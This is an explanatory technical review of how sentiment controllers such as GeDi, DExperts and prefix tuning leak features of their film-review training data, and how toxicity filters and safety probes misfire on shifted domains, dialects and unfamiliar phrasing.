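The word "cinematic" gains nothing in the example because the guide finds it equally likely under both labels. More generally, suppose that the guide's probability for a word is the product of a factor $d(x)$, which reflects the film-review domain and is the same under both labels, and a factor $s_c(x)$, which depends on the label. If the two labels are equally likely beforehand, then

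$$P(c \mid x) = \frac{d(x)\,s_c(x)}{d(x)\,s_c(x) + d(x)\,s_{\bar c}(x)} = \frac{s_c(x)}{s_c(x) + s_{\bar c}(x)}$$

and the domain factor disappears. The main model, which never trained on the reviews as a separate corpus, decides what the text is about.

Any difference between the labels stays in $s_c(x)$, even if it has nothing to do with sentiment. If reviewers mention a film's ending more often when they complain, the guide might give "ending" a probability of 0.004 under the positive label and 0.016 under the negative one. The probability of the positive label is then 0.2, and GeDi will avoid the word in a cheerful email about engineering works ending on Friday. Words that express sentiment only about films, such as "miscast", also stay in $s_c(x)$. A controller steering towards negative text will favour "miscast" wherever the main model gives it a chance. Likewise, a controller steering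 towards positive text will favour words such as "unpredictable", which is praise for a plot but not for a train service.

DExperts uses the same contrast. Liu and colleagues show that its formula is equivalent to multiplying the main model's probability by the ratio of the expert's probability to the anti-expert's, raised to the power $\alpha$. With their setting of $\alpha = 3.2$ and the invented probabilities above, "helpful" gets a weight of $4^{3.2}$, or about 84, "cinematic" gets 1, and "ending" gets about 1/84. Stronger control therefore amplifies a cue as much as it amplifies real sentiment.

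### GeDi on book text

Krause and colleagues tested the cancellation on 50 openings of book chapters, each at least 150 characters long. GPT-2 XL continued them with and without guidance. The guide also continued them by itself, as did CTRL, which had learned sentiment from Amazon reviews. Crowdworkers rated each text from 1 to 5 for positivity and for how much it resembled a book, and said whether it resembled a film review or an Amazon review. Each text got two ratings.

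The team trained the guide in two ways. Standard training teaches it only to predict the next word. Mixed training also teaches it to classify the review's sentiment. The table gives figures for text with a positive label before each slash and for text with a negative label after it.

| System | Positivity | Book-like | Resembled a film review | Resembled an Amazon review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeDi, standard training | 3.85 / 1.85 | 4.11 / 3.62 | 2% / 16% | 9% / 7% |
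| GeDi, mixed training | 3.65 / 1.98 | 4.19 / 4.02 | 2% / 7% | 1% / 8% |
| PPLM | 3.53 / 2.62 | 4.14 / 3.96 | 3% / 2% | 3% / 5% |
| Guide alone, standard training | 3.13 / 2.50 | 2.86 / 2.84 | 55% / 63% | 9% / 8% |
| Guide alone, mixed training | 3.36 / 2.15 | 2.92 / 2.68 | 61% / 65% | 11% / 8% |
| CTRL | 2.86 / 2.90 | 3.81 / 3.64 | 10% / 4% | 29% / 32% |
| GPT-2 XL, no control | 3.18 | 4.18 | 3% | 8% |

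When the guide generated text directly, raters judged 55% to 65% of its texts to be film reviews, compared with 3% for uncontrolled GPT-2 XL. Given an opening with a character thanking two visitors for coming and pulling up a chair, the guide continued under the negative label with "this is a very bad movie!", while the GeDi version stayed in the scene and had another character shout about rudeness. About 30% of CTRL's texts resembled Amazon reviews, and its texts were no more positive under the positive label than under the negative one.

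The same guide also controlled sentiment better when it weighted GPT-2 XL's word choices, as in GeDi, than when it wrote the text itself. With standard training, the gap in positivity between the two sentiment labels was 2.00 points under GeDi and 0.63 when the guide wrote the text. With mixed training, the gaps were 1.67 and 1.21. Part of the difference in book-likeness may come from size, because GPT-2 XL has more than four times as many parameters as the guide, but size can't explain why the guide wrote about films.

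GeDi didn't remove all the leakage. Under the negative label with standard training, raters judged 16% of texts to be film reviews. One of these begins in the same scene, turns into a long complaint about greasy food and ends with a rating of 0 and a note that the review is for "Volume 1". With about 100 ratings in each cell, the difference between 16% and the 3% for uncontrolled text is unlikely to be chance, but the 7% under mixed training is too close to 3% to rule chance out. Leakage under only one of the two labels would follow from the formula if film reviewers have a more distinctive vocabulary for complaints than for praise, though Krause and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

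PPLM leaked almost nothing, although its classifier was also trained on film reviews. Features that positive and negative reviews share don't help a classifier tell them apart, so PPLM also benefits from the contrast. PPLM's control was weaker, with a gap of 0.91.

The experiment has an uncontrolled baseline and a direct check for leakage, which many later experiments lack. It has no guide trained on books and no human ratings of sentiment in film reviews, so it measures neither a target drop nor a source drop. It does show that a sentiment signal from film reviews can greatly shift the tone of fiction while the text remains fiction.

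### DExperts on web text

When steered towards positive sentiment on neutral prompts from general web text, the full DExperts system wrote positive text 94% of the time. The positive expert, a copy of GPT-2 Large fine-tuned on film reviews, reached 80% on its own. The expert's text was also less probable according to a larger language model, with a perplexity of 64 compared with 46 for DExperts and 29 for plain GPT-2. Liu and colleagues explain that the experts are so specialised that they steer almost every text towards films.

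On prompts that plain GPT-2 always continued negatively, however, the positive expert alone produced a higher share of positive texts than DExperts, 44% to 36%. Leakage from the film reviews may have helped the expert here, since a text can score as positive by abandoning a gloomy prompt to praise a film. The reported scores don't show whether this happened, because Liu and colleagues didn't count the texts about films, and perplexity rises with any unusual wording.

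The closest equivalent to a native controller was a model trained further on the most positive 2% of documents in the web corpus that supplied the prompts. It wrote fluently, with a perplexity of 31, but only 77% of its texts on neutral prompts were positive. The imported film-review experts therefore produced positive text more often than a model trained on the target domain. The difference is not strictly a target drop, because the two controllers work in different ways.

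The evaluator was a sentiment classifier trained on SST-5, the same film-review collection used to train the imported experts, so it might have favoured them. One result suggests that this advantage was small. When Liu and colleagues retrained GeDi's guide on SST-5 instead of its original film reviews, GeDi's scores fell by 1 to 2 points. Both collections contain film reviews, though, so the evaluator could still be biased towards film language in general.

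Human raters compared DExperts with plain GPT-2, CTRL, PPLM, GeDi and the model trained on web documents. On negative prompts with a positive target, they preferred DExperts to all five on sentiment, fluency and relevance to the prompt. The comparison did not include the expert model generating text on its own.

### Measuring resemblance to the training corpus

*Attribute Alignment* (Yu, Yu and Sagae, 2021) measured training-domain leakage with a classifier trained on 2,000 examples each of film reviews, news articles and Wikipedia definitions. The classifier identified the source correctly 99.3% of the time. A sentiment controller's resemblance score is the probability, according to this classifier, that its text comes from the film reviews.

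Yu and colleagues' controller leaves GPT-2 Medium unchanged. The model processes the word "positive" or "negative", and a small trained network, the alignment function, transforms the resulting activations so that every later word can attend to them. When trained on film reviews, this function can learn the reviews' style along with the sentiment. They therefore added a separate input identifying the corpus, such as a marker for film reviews, hoping that it would capture the style, and left this input out when generating text.

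A further version applies what they call Bayes disentanglement. It estimates how likely a text $x$ is given both the attribute $a$ and the corpus $d$, and subtracts part of its likelihood given the corpus alone:

$$\log p(x \mid a) \;\sim\; \log p(x \mid a, d) - \lambda \log p(x \mid d)$$

They set $\lambda$ to 0.1 after trying 0.1, 0.5 and 1. On the 15 short openings from the PPLM evaluation, the results were:

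| System | Sentiment score | Resemblance to film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-2 | 49.2% | 18.3% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 | 78.8% | 92.2% |
| Alignment function only | 52.6% | 59.1% |
| With corpus input | 68.9% | 62.1% |
| With corpus input and Bayes step | 64.5% | 24.1% |
| PPLM | 57.0% | 26.1% |
| GeDi | 40.0% | 26.3% |

The separate corpus input improved sentiment control but did not reduce resemblance. The Bayes step reduced resemblance from 62.1% to 24.1%, removing about 87% of the excess over plain GPT-2's 18.3%. It also lost almost a quarter of the gain in sentiment over plain GPT-2. Yu and colleagues suggest that the attribute and the corpus remain partly mixed, so removing one removes some of the other. In a version trained only on strongly worded reviews, the step barely changed the success rate for positive text (81.6% to 80.9%) but lowered the rate for negative text from 54.5%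 to 36.8%.

The theoretical argument for the subtraction is weaker than the empirical result. By Bayes' rule, $p(x \mid a,d)/p(x \mid d)$ equals $p(a \mid x,d)/p(a \mid d)$, so full subtraction ($\lambda = 1$) would leave only a sentiment classifier much like GeDi's. Yu and colleagues' derivation treats $p(a \mid x,d)$ as constant for a given sentence, but this quantity is the sentiment signal. With $\lambda = 0.1$, most of the corpus's influence should remain after the subtraction. Yu and colleagues also changed the training objective for this version, so much of the improvement may come from training rather than from the subtraction during generation.

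The resemblance score has limits too. The classifier has only three categories, so it must assign an email or a story to one of them. Yu and colleagues also note that strongly emotional sentences look more like film reviews, so successful control can raise the score even when the text has no film content.

GeDi's sentiment score of 40.0% is below that of plain GPT-2, whereas Liu and colleagues measured 86% for positive text on neutral web prompts and Lorandi and Belz found 91% in their comparison of twelve systems. The GeDi run was probably faulty or badly configured for these prompts, so its low resemblance to film reviews is weak evidence about leakage when GeDi is working. Human raters judged its texts less like reviews than those of the Bayes version (1.44 against 1.91 out of 5), although the classifier rated GeDi's slightly higher.

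### Subtracting the whole training set

Ma and colleagues gave leakage a more general description in 2023. A training set has properties that nobody labelled, which they call implicit attributes, and a controller learns these along with the labelled one. Their method, focused prefix tuning, trains one prefix on the reviews with the wanted sentiment and a general prefix on all the reviews. It then combines the scores $z$ that the model gives each word under the two prefixes:

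$$P = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\alpha\, z^{\text{specific}} - (\alpha - 1)\, z^{\text{general}}\big)$$

A news-topic classifier was used to measure the unwanted signal, and it put up to 98% of the film reviews under science and technology. The score for this topic is an odd proxy for film content, but it rises when that content leaks into the generated text. Text generated with an ordinary prefix scored 90.6, compared with 77.5 for plain GPT-2 and 76.5 for DExperts. Focused prefix tuning lowered the score to 84.8, removing a little under half of the excess over plain GPT-2, and raised the sentiment score from 71.9 to 80.3. A variant that contrasts positive and negative reviews when training the specific prefixes reached 89.0 on sentiment, with nearly the same topic score.

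A simplified model explains why film content survived. Suppose that a word's score is the sum of a part $g$ for general language, a part $d$ for the film-review domain and a part $s$ for sentiment. The specific prefix then gives $g + d + s$ and the general prefix gives $g + d$. The formula yields

$$\alpha(g + d + s) - (\alpha - 1)(g + d) = g + d + \alpha s$$

so sentiment becomes stronger but the domain part remains. In DExperts, the main model supplies only $g$, and the subtraction of the anti-expert from the expert cancels $d$ before anything is added to it. The real scores don't add up so neatly, since focused prefix tuning did reduce the topic score. Still, the samples fit the model. When asked to continue "The last time" positively, focused prefix tuning wrote about a film that was a turning point in the speaker's career, and DExperts wrote about an autograph.

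The sum also explains why one variant failed. Ma and colleagues replaced the general prefix with plain GPT-2, which has no film-review part to subtract, so the result is $g + \alpha d + \alpha s$. This amplifies the domain as much as the sentiment. The sentiment score fell to 67.9, lower than with the ordinary prefix, and the topic score was 90.0, almost as high as with the ordinary prefix.

### What replaced these methods, and whether it leaks

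For most uses, an instruction to a larger model has replaced these controllers. Yu and colleagues found that putting the word "positive" or "negative" before a prompt had almost no effect on GPT-2, which scored 52% with the word and 49% without it. Lorandi and Belz found that Llama 2 70B reached 91% with a plain instruction, level with GeDi, without a trained controller. Fine-tuning and steering vectors remain in use where prompting is not enough.

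Leakage in fine-tuned models persists even when their ordinary answers don't show it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, none of them sentiment controllers. Each was fine-tuned on a narrow set of texts, such as documents containing false facts about baking or examples of risky financial advice.

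The team ran each fine-tuned model and its original version on the first few tokens of 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference in their activations. They then added this average to the fine-tuned model's activations as it answered 20 unrelated requests. Asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model trained on baking documents produced a heading about a cake-baking method, and the one trained on financial advice recommended high-growth stocks. The original model never saw the narrow training data, so the difference still contains the domain, as it did when Ma and colleagues subtracted plain GPT-2.

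The size of this effect depends on amplification, because the team used the greatest steering strength at which the text stayed coherent. To test how visible the traces were without it, they had an AI agent guess what each model had been trained on. Given the steered texts and five questions to each model, the agent identified the broad subject for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, even with 50 questions. An evaluator who looks only at ordinary outputs could therefore miss much of what a controller has learned.

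Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting, since every training text shares the same subject and the model can do better by always predicting it. When they mixed general web text into the training data, even one web text for every ten narrow ones reduced the trace substantially, and with two web texts for every narrow one, the steered text was close to the baseline. However, the models also learned the intended facts less well, most clearly in the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. Broad training on chat data left few or no traces. By the same logic, a company that fine-tunes a current model on film reviews alone should expect some leakage, and could reduce it by adding ordinary text.

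With prompting, unwanted content can leak from the prompt instead of the training corpus. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) reports that earlier researchers found irrelevant content in a prompt influenced the themes of the output in 13 models, and that larger models leaked more. *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?* (2025) examines the same problem for sentiment, using prompts that place a cheerful, neutral or gloomy sentence, such as one about losing some keys, before an unrelated sentence for the model to complete. A film review pasted into the prompt as an example of a cheerful tone could therefore bring films into a railway company's email, although neither paper tested this.

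Steering vectors have the same strength and weakness as GeDi's contrast. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) illustrates the contrasting pairs used to build such a vector with one speaker who is happy because it is sunny and another who is unhappy because it is raining. A vector built from many pairs like this would make text mention sunny weather more often as well as sound happier.

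## Toxicity filters applied to text unlike their training data

The simplest way to control text with a classifier is to filter finished answers. Zheng and colleagues worked out the mathematics of this method and tested it on toxicity, which usually means rudeness or disrespect likely to make people leave a discussion. A filter adds no words of its own, so it is unlikely to turn an email about trains into a film review. It can still let toxic text through or discard harmless text.

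### The mathematics of filtering

Let $p_h(x)$ be the probability that the model writes the text $x$ in response to the prompt $h$, and let $y$ be 1 if the text is toxic and 0 if it isn't. The true relation between text and toxicity, $p^*(y \mid x)$, is by assumption the same for every prompt, so the joint probability of a text and its label is

$$p_h^*(x, y) = p_h(x)\, p^*(y \mid x)$$

By Bayes' rule, the ideal output is the model's own distribution, restricted to non-toxic text:

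$$p_h^*(x \mid y=0) = \frac{p_h(x)\, p^*(y=0 \mid x)}{\int p_h(x')\, p^*(y=0 \mid x')\, dx'}$$

The denominator is the share of the model's answers to this prompt that are not toxic. It is the same for every $x$, so it only rescales the probabilities. Nobody knows $p^*$, so a trained classifier $p_{\hat\theta}$ takes its place:

$$p_{h,\hat\theta}(x \mid y=0) \;\propto\; p_h(x)\, p_{\hat\theta}(y=0 \mid x)$$

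This is the formula for reweighting the next word, applied to whole texts. To sample from the resulting distribution, the system generates an answer with the model, keeps it with the probability that the classifier gives for "not toxic", and repeats until it keeps one.

A prompt can make filtered output more toxic by leading the model to write more toxic answers and by eliciting toxic answers that the classifier misses. Suppose that 10% of the model's answers to a harmless prompt are toxic, and that the filter keeps 95% of the civil answers and 10% of the toxic ones. Toxic text then makes up 1.2% of the output. A provocative prompt that makes 40% of the answers toxic raises this share to 6.6%, even though the filter's error rates are unchanged. If the toxic answers also lack the features that the classifier learned to detect, so that the filter keeps 60% of them, the share reaches 30%.

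The classifier becomes less accurate because it learned from a different mix of texts, $p_{\mathcal D}(x)$, such as comments on a news site. Training minimises its average loss on that mix:

$$R_{\mathcal D}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{p_{\mathcal D}(x)\,p^*(y \mid x)}\big[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Filtering the answers to prompt $h$ requires a low value of $R_h(\theta)$, which has the same formula with $p_h$ in place of $p_{\mathcal D}$. A perfect classifier would minimise both, but a real one makes errors, and training does little to correct them on texts that are rare in $p_{\mathcal D}$. These errors matter when a prompt leads the model to write mostly such texts. No single training collection can match the $p_h$ of every prompt, so Zheng and colleagues treat each prompt as a new domain.

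### Training a classifier to ignore unstable cues

Invariant learning tries to solve this problem with training data from several sources, called environments, such as Reddit posts and newspaper comments. The meaning of a toxic remark should make it toxic in every environment, whereas a cue such as bad grammar may go with toxicity on Reddit and not in the newspaper. Invariant risk minimisation therefore looks for a classifier that is the best possible one in each environment separately:

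$$\min_\theta \sum_{e} R_e(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta \in \arg\min_{\theta'} R_e(\theta') \ \text{ for every environment } e$$

Solving this directly is impractical, so researchers add a penalty to ordinary training instead. One method, V-REx, penalises differences in loss between the $m$ environments, with a weight $\beta$:

$$\sum_{e=1}^{m} R_e(\theta) + \beta\, \mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(\theta), \ldots, R_m(\theta)\big)$$

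One of Zheng and colleagues' experiments shows why this might work. They took about 50,000 comments from CivilComments, a set of reader comments from an online news platform labeled for toxicity, and flipped a quarter of the labels. They then put a special token in front of each comment. The token matched the label 90% of the time in one half of the training data and 99% in the other.

In a simplified calculation, a classifier that uses only the token, with 94.5% confidence throughout, has an average loss of 0.34 in one half and 0.09 in the other. A classifier that uses only the wording can't do better than 0.56 in either half, because a quarter of the labels are wrong. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so it selects the token classifier. V-REx also penalises variation in loss between the halves, which only the token classifier has, so it selects the wording classifier once $\beta$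 exceeds about 43.

The method needs environments in which the cue varies in strength, but in practice nobody may know what the cue is. Zheng and colleagues propose a procedure called EVIAN ("Environments via Negativa") that creates these environments from a single collection of texts. It first corrupts every text in a way that should destroy the real evidence of toxicity and leave the cues. A simple classifier then learns to predict the original labels from the corrupted texts, and whatever it can predict must come from the cues. Finally, the procedure groups the original texts by this prediction, and these groups serve as the environments. Texts in the same group should contain similar cues, so a classifier that does equally well in all the groups can't depend on them.

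The method depends on how the text is corrupted. Zheng and colleagues tried scrambling the word order, because "We shouldn't respect people from minority backgrounds" becomes far less offensive when reordered as "Shouldn't we respect people from minority backgrounds?" But an insult is still an insult in a scrambled sentence, so the corrupted text keeps some of the real evidence of toxicity. They also tried discarding the text and keeping only metadata, namely labels for the groups a comment mentions and for whether it is sexually explicit. Mentioning a group is plausibly just a cue unrelated to toxicity, but this is less clear for sexual explicitness.

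### Planted cues

In the token experiment, Zheng and colleagues tested the classifiers on data in which the token agreed with the label to varying degrees. All the classifiers got worse as the token became less reliable. When the change was large, classifiers trained with V-REx declined less than those trained ordinarily, and a higher $\beta$ helped more. The choice of $\beta$ made little difference when the change was small.

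They also planted a more natural cue, bad grammar. They used GPT-3 to rewrite the toxic comments in the training set and the non-toxic comments in the test set with added mistakes. Toxic comments averaged 6.1 errors in training and 1.6 in the test, while non-toxic ones averaged 1.8 and 6.4. To create the environments for V-REx, they used a grammar checker to split the training comments into those with more errors than the median and those with fewer.

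| Training method | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 6% | 0.05 |
| V-REx, random groups | 8% | 0.05 |
| V-REx, grouped by errors, β = 10 | 9% | 0.10 |
| V-REx, grouped by errors, β = 20 | 12% | 0.17 |
| V-REx, grouped by errors, β = 50 | 12% | 0.10 |
| V-REx, grouped by errors, β = 100 | 16% | 0.21 |

F1 combines the share of toxic texts that a classifier catches with the share of flagged texts that are toxic, and its maximum is 1. Guessing would be about 50% accurate, so all of these classifiers did far worse than chance. The classifier with 6% accuracy had learned to detect bad grammar, or some other trace of GPT-3's rewriting, and called those comments toxic. The best V-REx classifier was still wrong 84% of the time, although the researchers knew the cue and had built the environments around it.

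More recent results for planted cues are better. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, planted cues in three collections: book reviews, news articles and film plots. They used another version of the penalty:

$$\sum_{e} \Big[ R_e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1} R_e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big]$$

Here $\Phi$ is the classifier's raw scores and $w$ is a number that multiplies them all. The penalty is large if scaling the scores slightly up or down would lower the loss in some environment. In the token example, a classifier with 94.5% confidence is overconfident in the half where the token is right 90% of the time and underconfident in the half where it is right 99% of the time, so it is penalized in both. A classifier that uses the wording is right 75% of the time in each half, so it can avoid the penalty.

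Grunenwald and colleagues planted the cues in three ways in each collection and reversed them in the test. Their method beat ordinary training in all nine cases, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. When the cue still held, it scored 2.2 to 11.7 points lower because it did not use a helpful signal. They attribute the mixed results of such methods in language tasks to the environments, since earlier studies found little benefit with natural genres and more with environments built to differ in a known bias. A company that filters a chatbot's answers usually has only natural environments.

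### Toxic text from GPT-3

Zheng and colleagues then tested filters on text from GPT-3, without planting anything. They trained classifiers on 28,000 CivilComments examples, starting from BERT, a small language model often used as a base for classifiers. One test set contained GPT-3's continuations of sentences from web pages linked on Reddit. For the other, which they called "personification", they asked GPT-3 for a creative but controversial or hateful statement by someone in a given profession, such as a door-to-door salesperson, during a heated conversation about politics, sport, religion or relationships. Human annotators labelled about 1,000 texts in each set for toxicity.

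A classifier trained the ordinary way reached an F1 of 0.54 on the web prompts and 0.16 on the personification prompts. The loss also varied a great deal between personification prompts that differed by only a few words, while the best invariant classifier was more stable. It is unclear whether the lower F1 reflects a loss of control or a harder domain, because no classifier was trained on GPT-3's text for comparison. F1 also depends on how common toxic text is, which may differ between the two sets.

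Zheng and colleagues chose the invariant methods' setting, $\beta$, by holding out part of the CivilComments data in one comparison, and by using half of GPT-3's labelled texts and testing on the rest in another. Besides V-REx, they tried two methods that make the classifier's internal representations similar across environments. The table shows the results of ordinary training and the most informative V-REx results, averaged over five runs.

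| Method | Data used to choose settings | Web prompts: loss | Web prompts: F1 | Personification: loss | Personification: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Comments | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.16 |
| V-REx, EVIAN with metadata | Comments | 0.63 | 0.57 | 1.01 | 0.16 |
| Ordinary training | GPT-3 text | 0.65 | 0.53 | 1.02 | 0.14 |
| V-REx, grouped by identity mentions | GPT-3 text | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.22 |
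| V-REx, EVIAN with metadata | GPT-3 text | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.18 |

No invariant method did significantly better than ordinary training when settings were chosen on comments. When settings were chosen on GPT-3's text, EVIAN with metadata reduced the loss on personification prompts from 1.02 to 0.69, which Zheng and colleagues call a significant improvement. F1 rose from 0.14 to 0.18, a small gain compared with the standard deviation of 0.11 between runs.

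The lower loss is also little evidence that the invariant classifier became better at recognising toxic statements. A classifier that gave every text a 50% chance of being toxic would have a loss of $\ln 2$, or 0.69. The invariant classifier's loss seems to have fallen mostly because it stopped making confident mistakes. Scrambling the word order did no better than ordinary training on either test set, as one would expect if the scrambled text still contained real evidence of toxicity.

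Google's Perspective service, a commercial classifier, had the same problem. Zheng and colleagues measured its agreement with the human labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.36 on the web prompts and 0.15 on the personification prompts. Perspective scored a continuation containing the phrase "complete idiot" at 0.79, though the annotator considered it harmless, and an angry outburst beginning with "backside" at 0.05, though the annotator considered it toxic. Perspective was trained on online discussions, which probably resemble GPT-3's continuations of Reddit-linked pages more than they resemble the invented statements.

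Some of the low agreement arises because people also disagree with each other about toxicity. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) had at least three people rate each generated text, and the raters' agreement was 0.49 on Krippendorff's alpha, a similar statistic. By comparison, 0.36 looks respectable, though 0.15 is still poor.

Comparisons like these will be impossible to rerun once Perspective API closes, which will happen after 31 December 2026 according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) criticises researchers for adopting a company's tool as their standard measure and continuing to use it after its problems were known. It also asks Google to release the model's weights.

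### Dialect and identity words as cues

Labelled comments contain unintended cues. Two papers from 2021 examined how detoxification affects African American English, a dialect with its own grammar and pronunciation, and text that mentions minority groups. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) made GPT-2 Medium less toxic in four ways: fine-tuning it on non-toxic comments, applying PPLM, applying GeDi, and using a filter that kept the least toxic of ten texts. All four methods used CivilComments as training data.

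They then measured perplexity, which is higher the less probable a model finds a text, on tweets that Perspective had rated non-toxic. Some tweets came in pairs with the same content, one in African American English and one in White-aligned English, the variety associated with white Americans. Others mentioned a minority group. PPLM multiplied the model's perplexity by 2.1 on the White-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on those that mentioned minorities. Unmodified GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on the African American English tweets as on their White-aligned versions. When Xu and colleagues increased the strength of GeDi, which amplifies cues along with the attribute, this ratio rose to about 400.

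Perplexity can't reveal the harm done by a filter, as Welbl and colleagues prove. Suppose that a filter keeps every text with a probability of at least $\varepsilon$. After filtering, each text is then at least $\varepsilon$ times as probable as before, because the rescaling can only raise its probability. For a text of $n$ tokens, this means that

$$\text{loss per token after filtering} \;\le\; \text{loss per token before} - \tfrac{1}{n}\ln \varepsilon$$

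If a filter discarded three quarters of all texts about women, the loss per token on a 100-token text about a woman would rise by at most 0.014. That is negligible for a model whose loss is above 2, but readers would notice the missing texts.

Xu and colleagues therefore also gave each model the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect and had three crowdworkers compare every continuation with one from unmodified GPT-2. All four methods reduced toxicity, but they produced worse continuations of the African American English prompts than of the White-aligned ones in fluency, style and relevance to the topic. The largest difference was in relevance, because the models tended to change the subject. With GeDi, crowdworkers preferred the detoxified text for relevance only half as often on African American English prompts as on White-aligned prompts. Fifty prompts per dialect is a small sample,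 but the difference was in the same direction for every method.

Welbl and colleagues used a model with 1.4 billion parameters. They filtered its output with a BERT classifier trained on CivilComments, which was 96.8% accurate on held-out comments. For each continuation, they sampled up to four texts and stopped at the first with a toxicity score below 0.01. They had the model continue each prompt 25 times and counted how often at least one continuation scored above 0.5 on Perspective. Filtering reduced this from 44% to 5% for non-toxic prompts and from 87% to 31% for toxic ones. They also tried removing from the training data every document with a Perspective score above a threshold. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left 22% of the documents.

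Human raters confirmed that these methods reduced toxicity, but after strong detoxification they judged most of the texts with high Perspective scores to be harmless. This is partly because false alarms make up a larger share of the flagged texts when few toxic texts are left. But the false alarms were also linked to the word "gay", which appeared in 30.2% of the texts that scored above 0.5 from the model trained on the most strictly filtered data.

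Dialect prompts gave a similar result. Before detoxification, Perspective scored at least one continuation as toxic for 72% of the African American English tweets and 59% of the White-aligned ones. After the strictest filtering of the training data, these figures fell to 22% and 14%. Human raters found almost no difference between the dialects before detoxification (0.11 and 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1) or after it (0.02 and 0.04). With 100 texts per group, the ratings are too imprecise to rule out a small difference, but they don't support the large one in Perspective's scores.

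An alternative to the cue explanation is that African American English is rare in the training data of language models, and any change to a model might do the most damage where the model is already weakest. One result of Welbl and colleagues counts against this. Before filtering, their model had a lower loss on Wikipedia sentences about Hispanic Americans (3.46) than on sentences about European Americans (3.68), yet filtering the training data raised the loss on sentences about Hispanic Americans more than on those about any other ethnic group. The model was not initially weak on these sentences, so bias in the filter is the more likely cause.

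Xu and colleagues trace those preferences to the labeled data. They point to annotators who don't know African American English and misjudge it as toxic, and to the large number of toxic comments about minorities, which ties the words for these groups to the toxic label. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews further evidence, including a study in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

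Invariant learning may not help with a cue like this. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), also described in the review, trained classifiers on five Twitter collections and found that all of them flagged African American English as abusive more often than standard English. The methods above discard cues that change between environments, but this cue pointed in the same direction in every collection. If annotators everywhere share a bias, a classifier can have that bias and still score equally well in every environment when tested against their labels.

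### What later studies found

Dialect still affects safety classifiers. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that toxic-bert, a widely used open classifier, gave African American English an average toxicity score 1.8 times that of standard American English and an average identity-hate score 8.8 times as high. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) examined 17 reward models, which score a language model's answers during training to teach it what people prefer. Their accuracy was 0.04 lower on average for African American English, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. This training could pass a reward model's bias on to the language model, even if nobody filters its output.

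*Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) provides the most direct test of whether classifiers react to dialect or only to unfamiliar text. It studied the filters that block harmful requests to image generators. Kim and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to translate 4,616 prompts from standard American English into African American, Chicano, Singaporean, Indian and Jamaican English. For each dialect version, they also added random typing errors to a copy of the standard prompt until it was as far from the original as the dialect version was, as measured by a model that represents meaning as a list of numbers.

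An open-source filter called NSFW-T wrongly flagged 15.6% of harmless prompts in standard English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. Typing errors changed its false alarm rate by less than half a percentage point, so unfamiliarity alone can't explain the increase. The rate was unchanged for Indian English and fell for Jamaican English. OpenAI's moderation service instead missed more toxic prompts in some dialects, catching 30.0% in standard English but 26.9% in African American English and 25.4% in Jamaican English.

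Kim and colleagues then retrained a filter of the NSFW-T type. When every training example was in standard English, its false-alarm rates on dialect and standard prompts differed by 11.5 points on average. With 1% of the examples in dialect, the difference was about 0.1 points. The test was easy, however, because the dialect prompts for training and testing came from the same automatic translation, and because the toxic prompts came from a benchmark of risky requests and the harmless ones from photo captions, so a classifier could do well by recognising the source.

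Classifiers trained on safety data often learn to recognise a text's source instead of whether it is harmful. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied probes, small classifiers that use a language model's activations to predict whether a request is harmful. The probes were at least 98% accurate on held-out requests from the collections they were trained on, but between 0% and 43% accurate on two other collections of harmful requests.

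Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to make harmful requests harmless while keeping their sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless requests. When GPT-4o also rephrased them, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%, so the probes had evidently learned the phrasing typical of the harmful collections. They also reacted to alarming words, flagging 40% to 80% of harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program).

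*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much this shortcut inflates reported results. The study used 105,000 prompts from 18 collections, many of which were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, and trained probes on all but one collection at a time. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the AUC (the probability that a malicious prompt gets a higher score than a harmless one) was 0.996 under the usual method, which tests on unseen prompts from the same collections, and 0.912 on collections left out of training. Across four language models, the gap was between 8.0 and 16.5 points.

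Of the 50 features that mattered most to a probe on the Llama model, 28% lost at least half their weight or changed sign when Fomin left out some collection. Removing them barely changed the AUC because other features took their place, and he doesn't claim that they cause the gap. He also tried seven standard remedies, including reweighting the examples and removing the directions that identify a collection, and the best improved the result by 0.7 points. The directions that identify collections overlap with those that indicate harm, so removing one kind damages the other.

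These results are compatible with the success of Kim and colleagues, who added examples from the target dialects to the training data, whereas Fomin's remedies used no data from the new collection. Zheng and colleagues also needed data from the target domain, in their case texts from GPT-3, to choose their settings. Without such examples, general methods for finding stable features have helped little on natural data.

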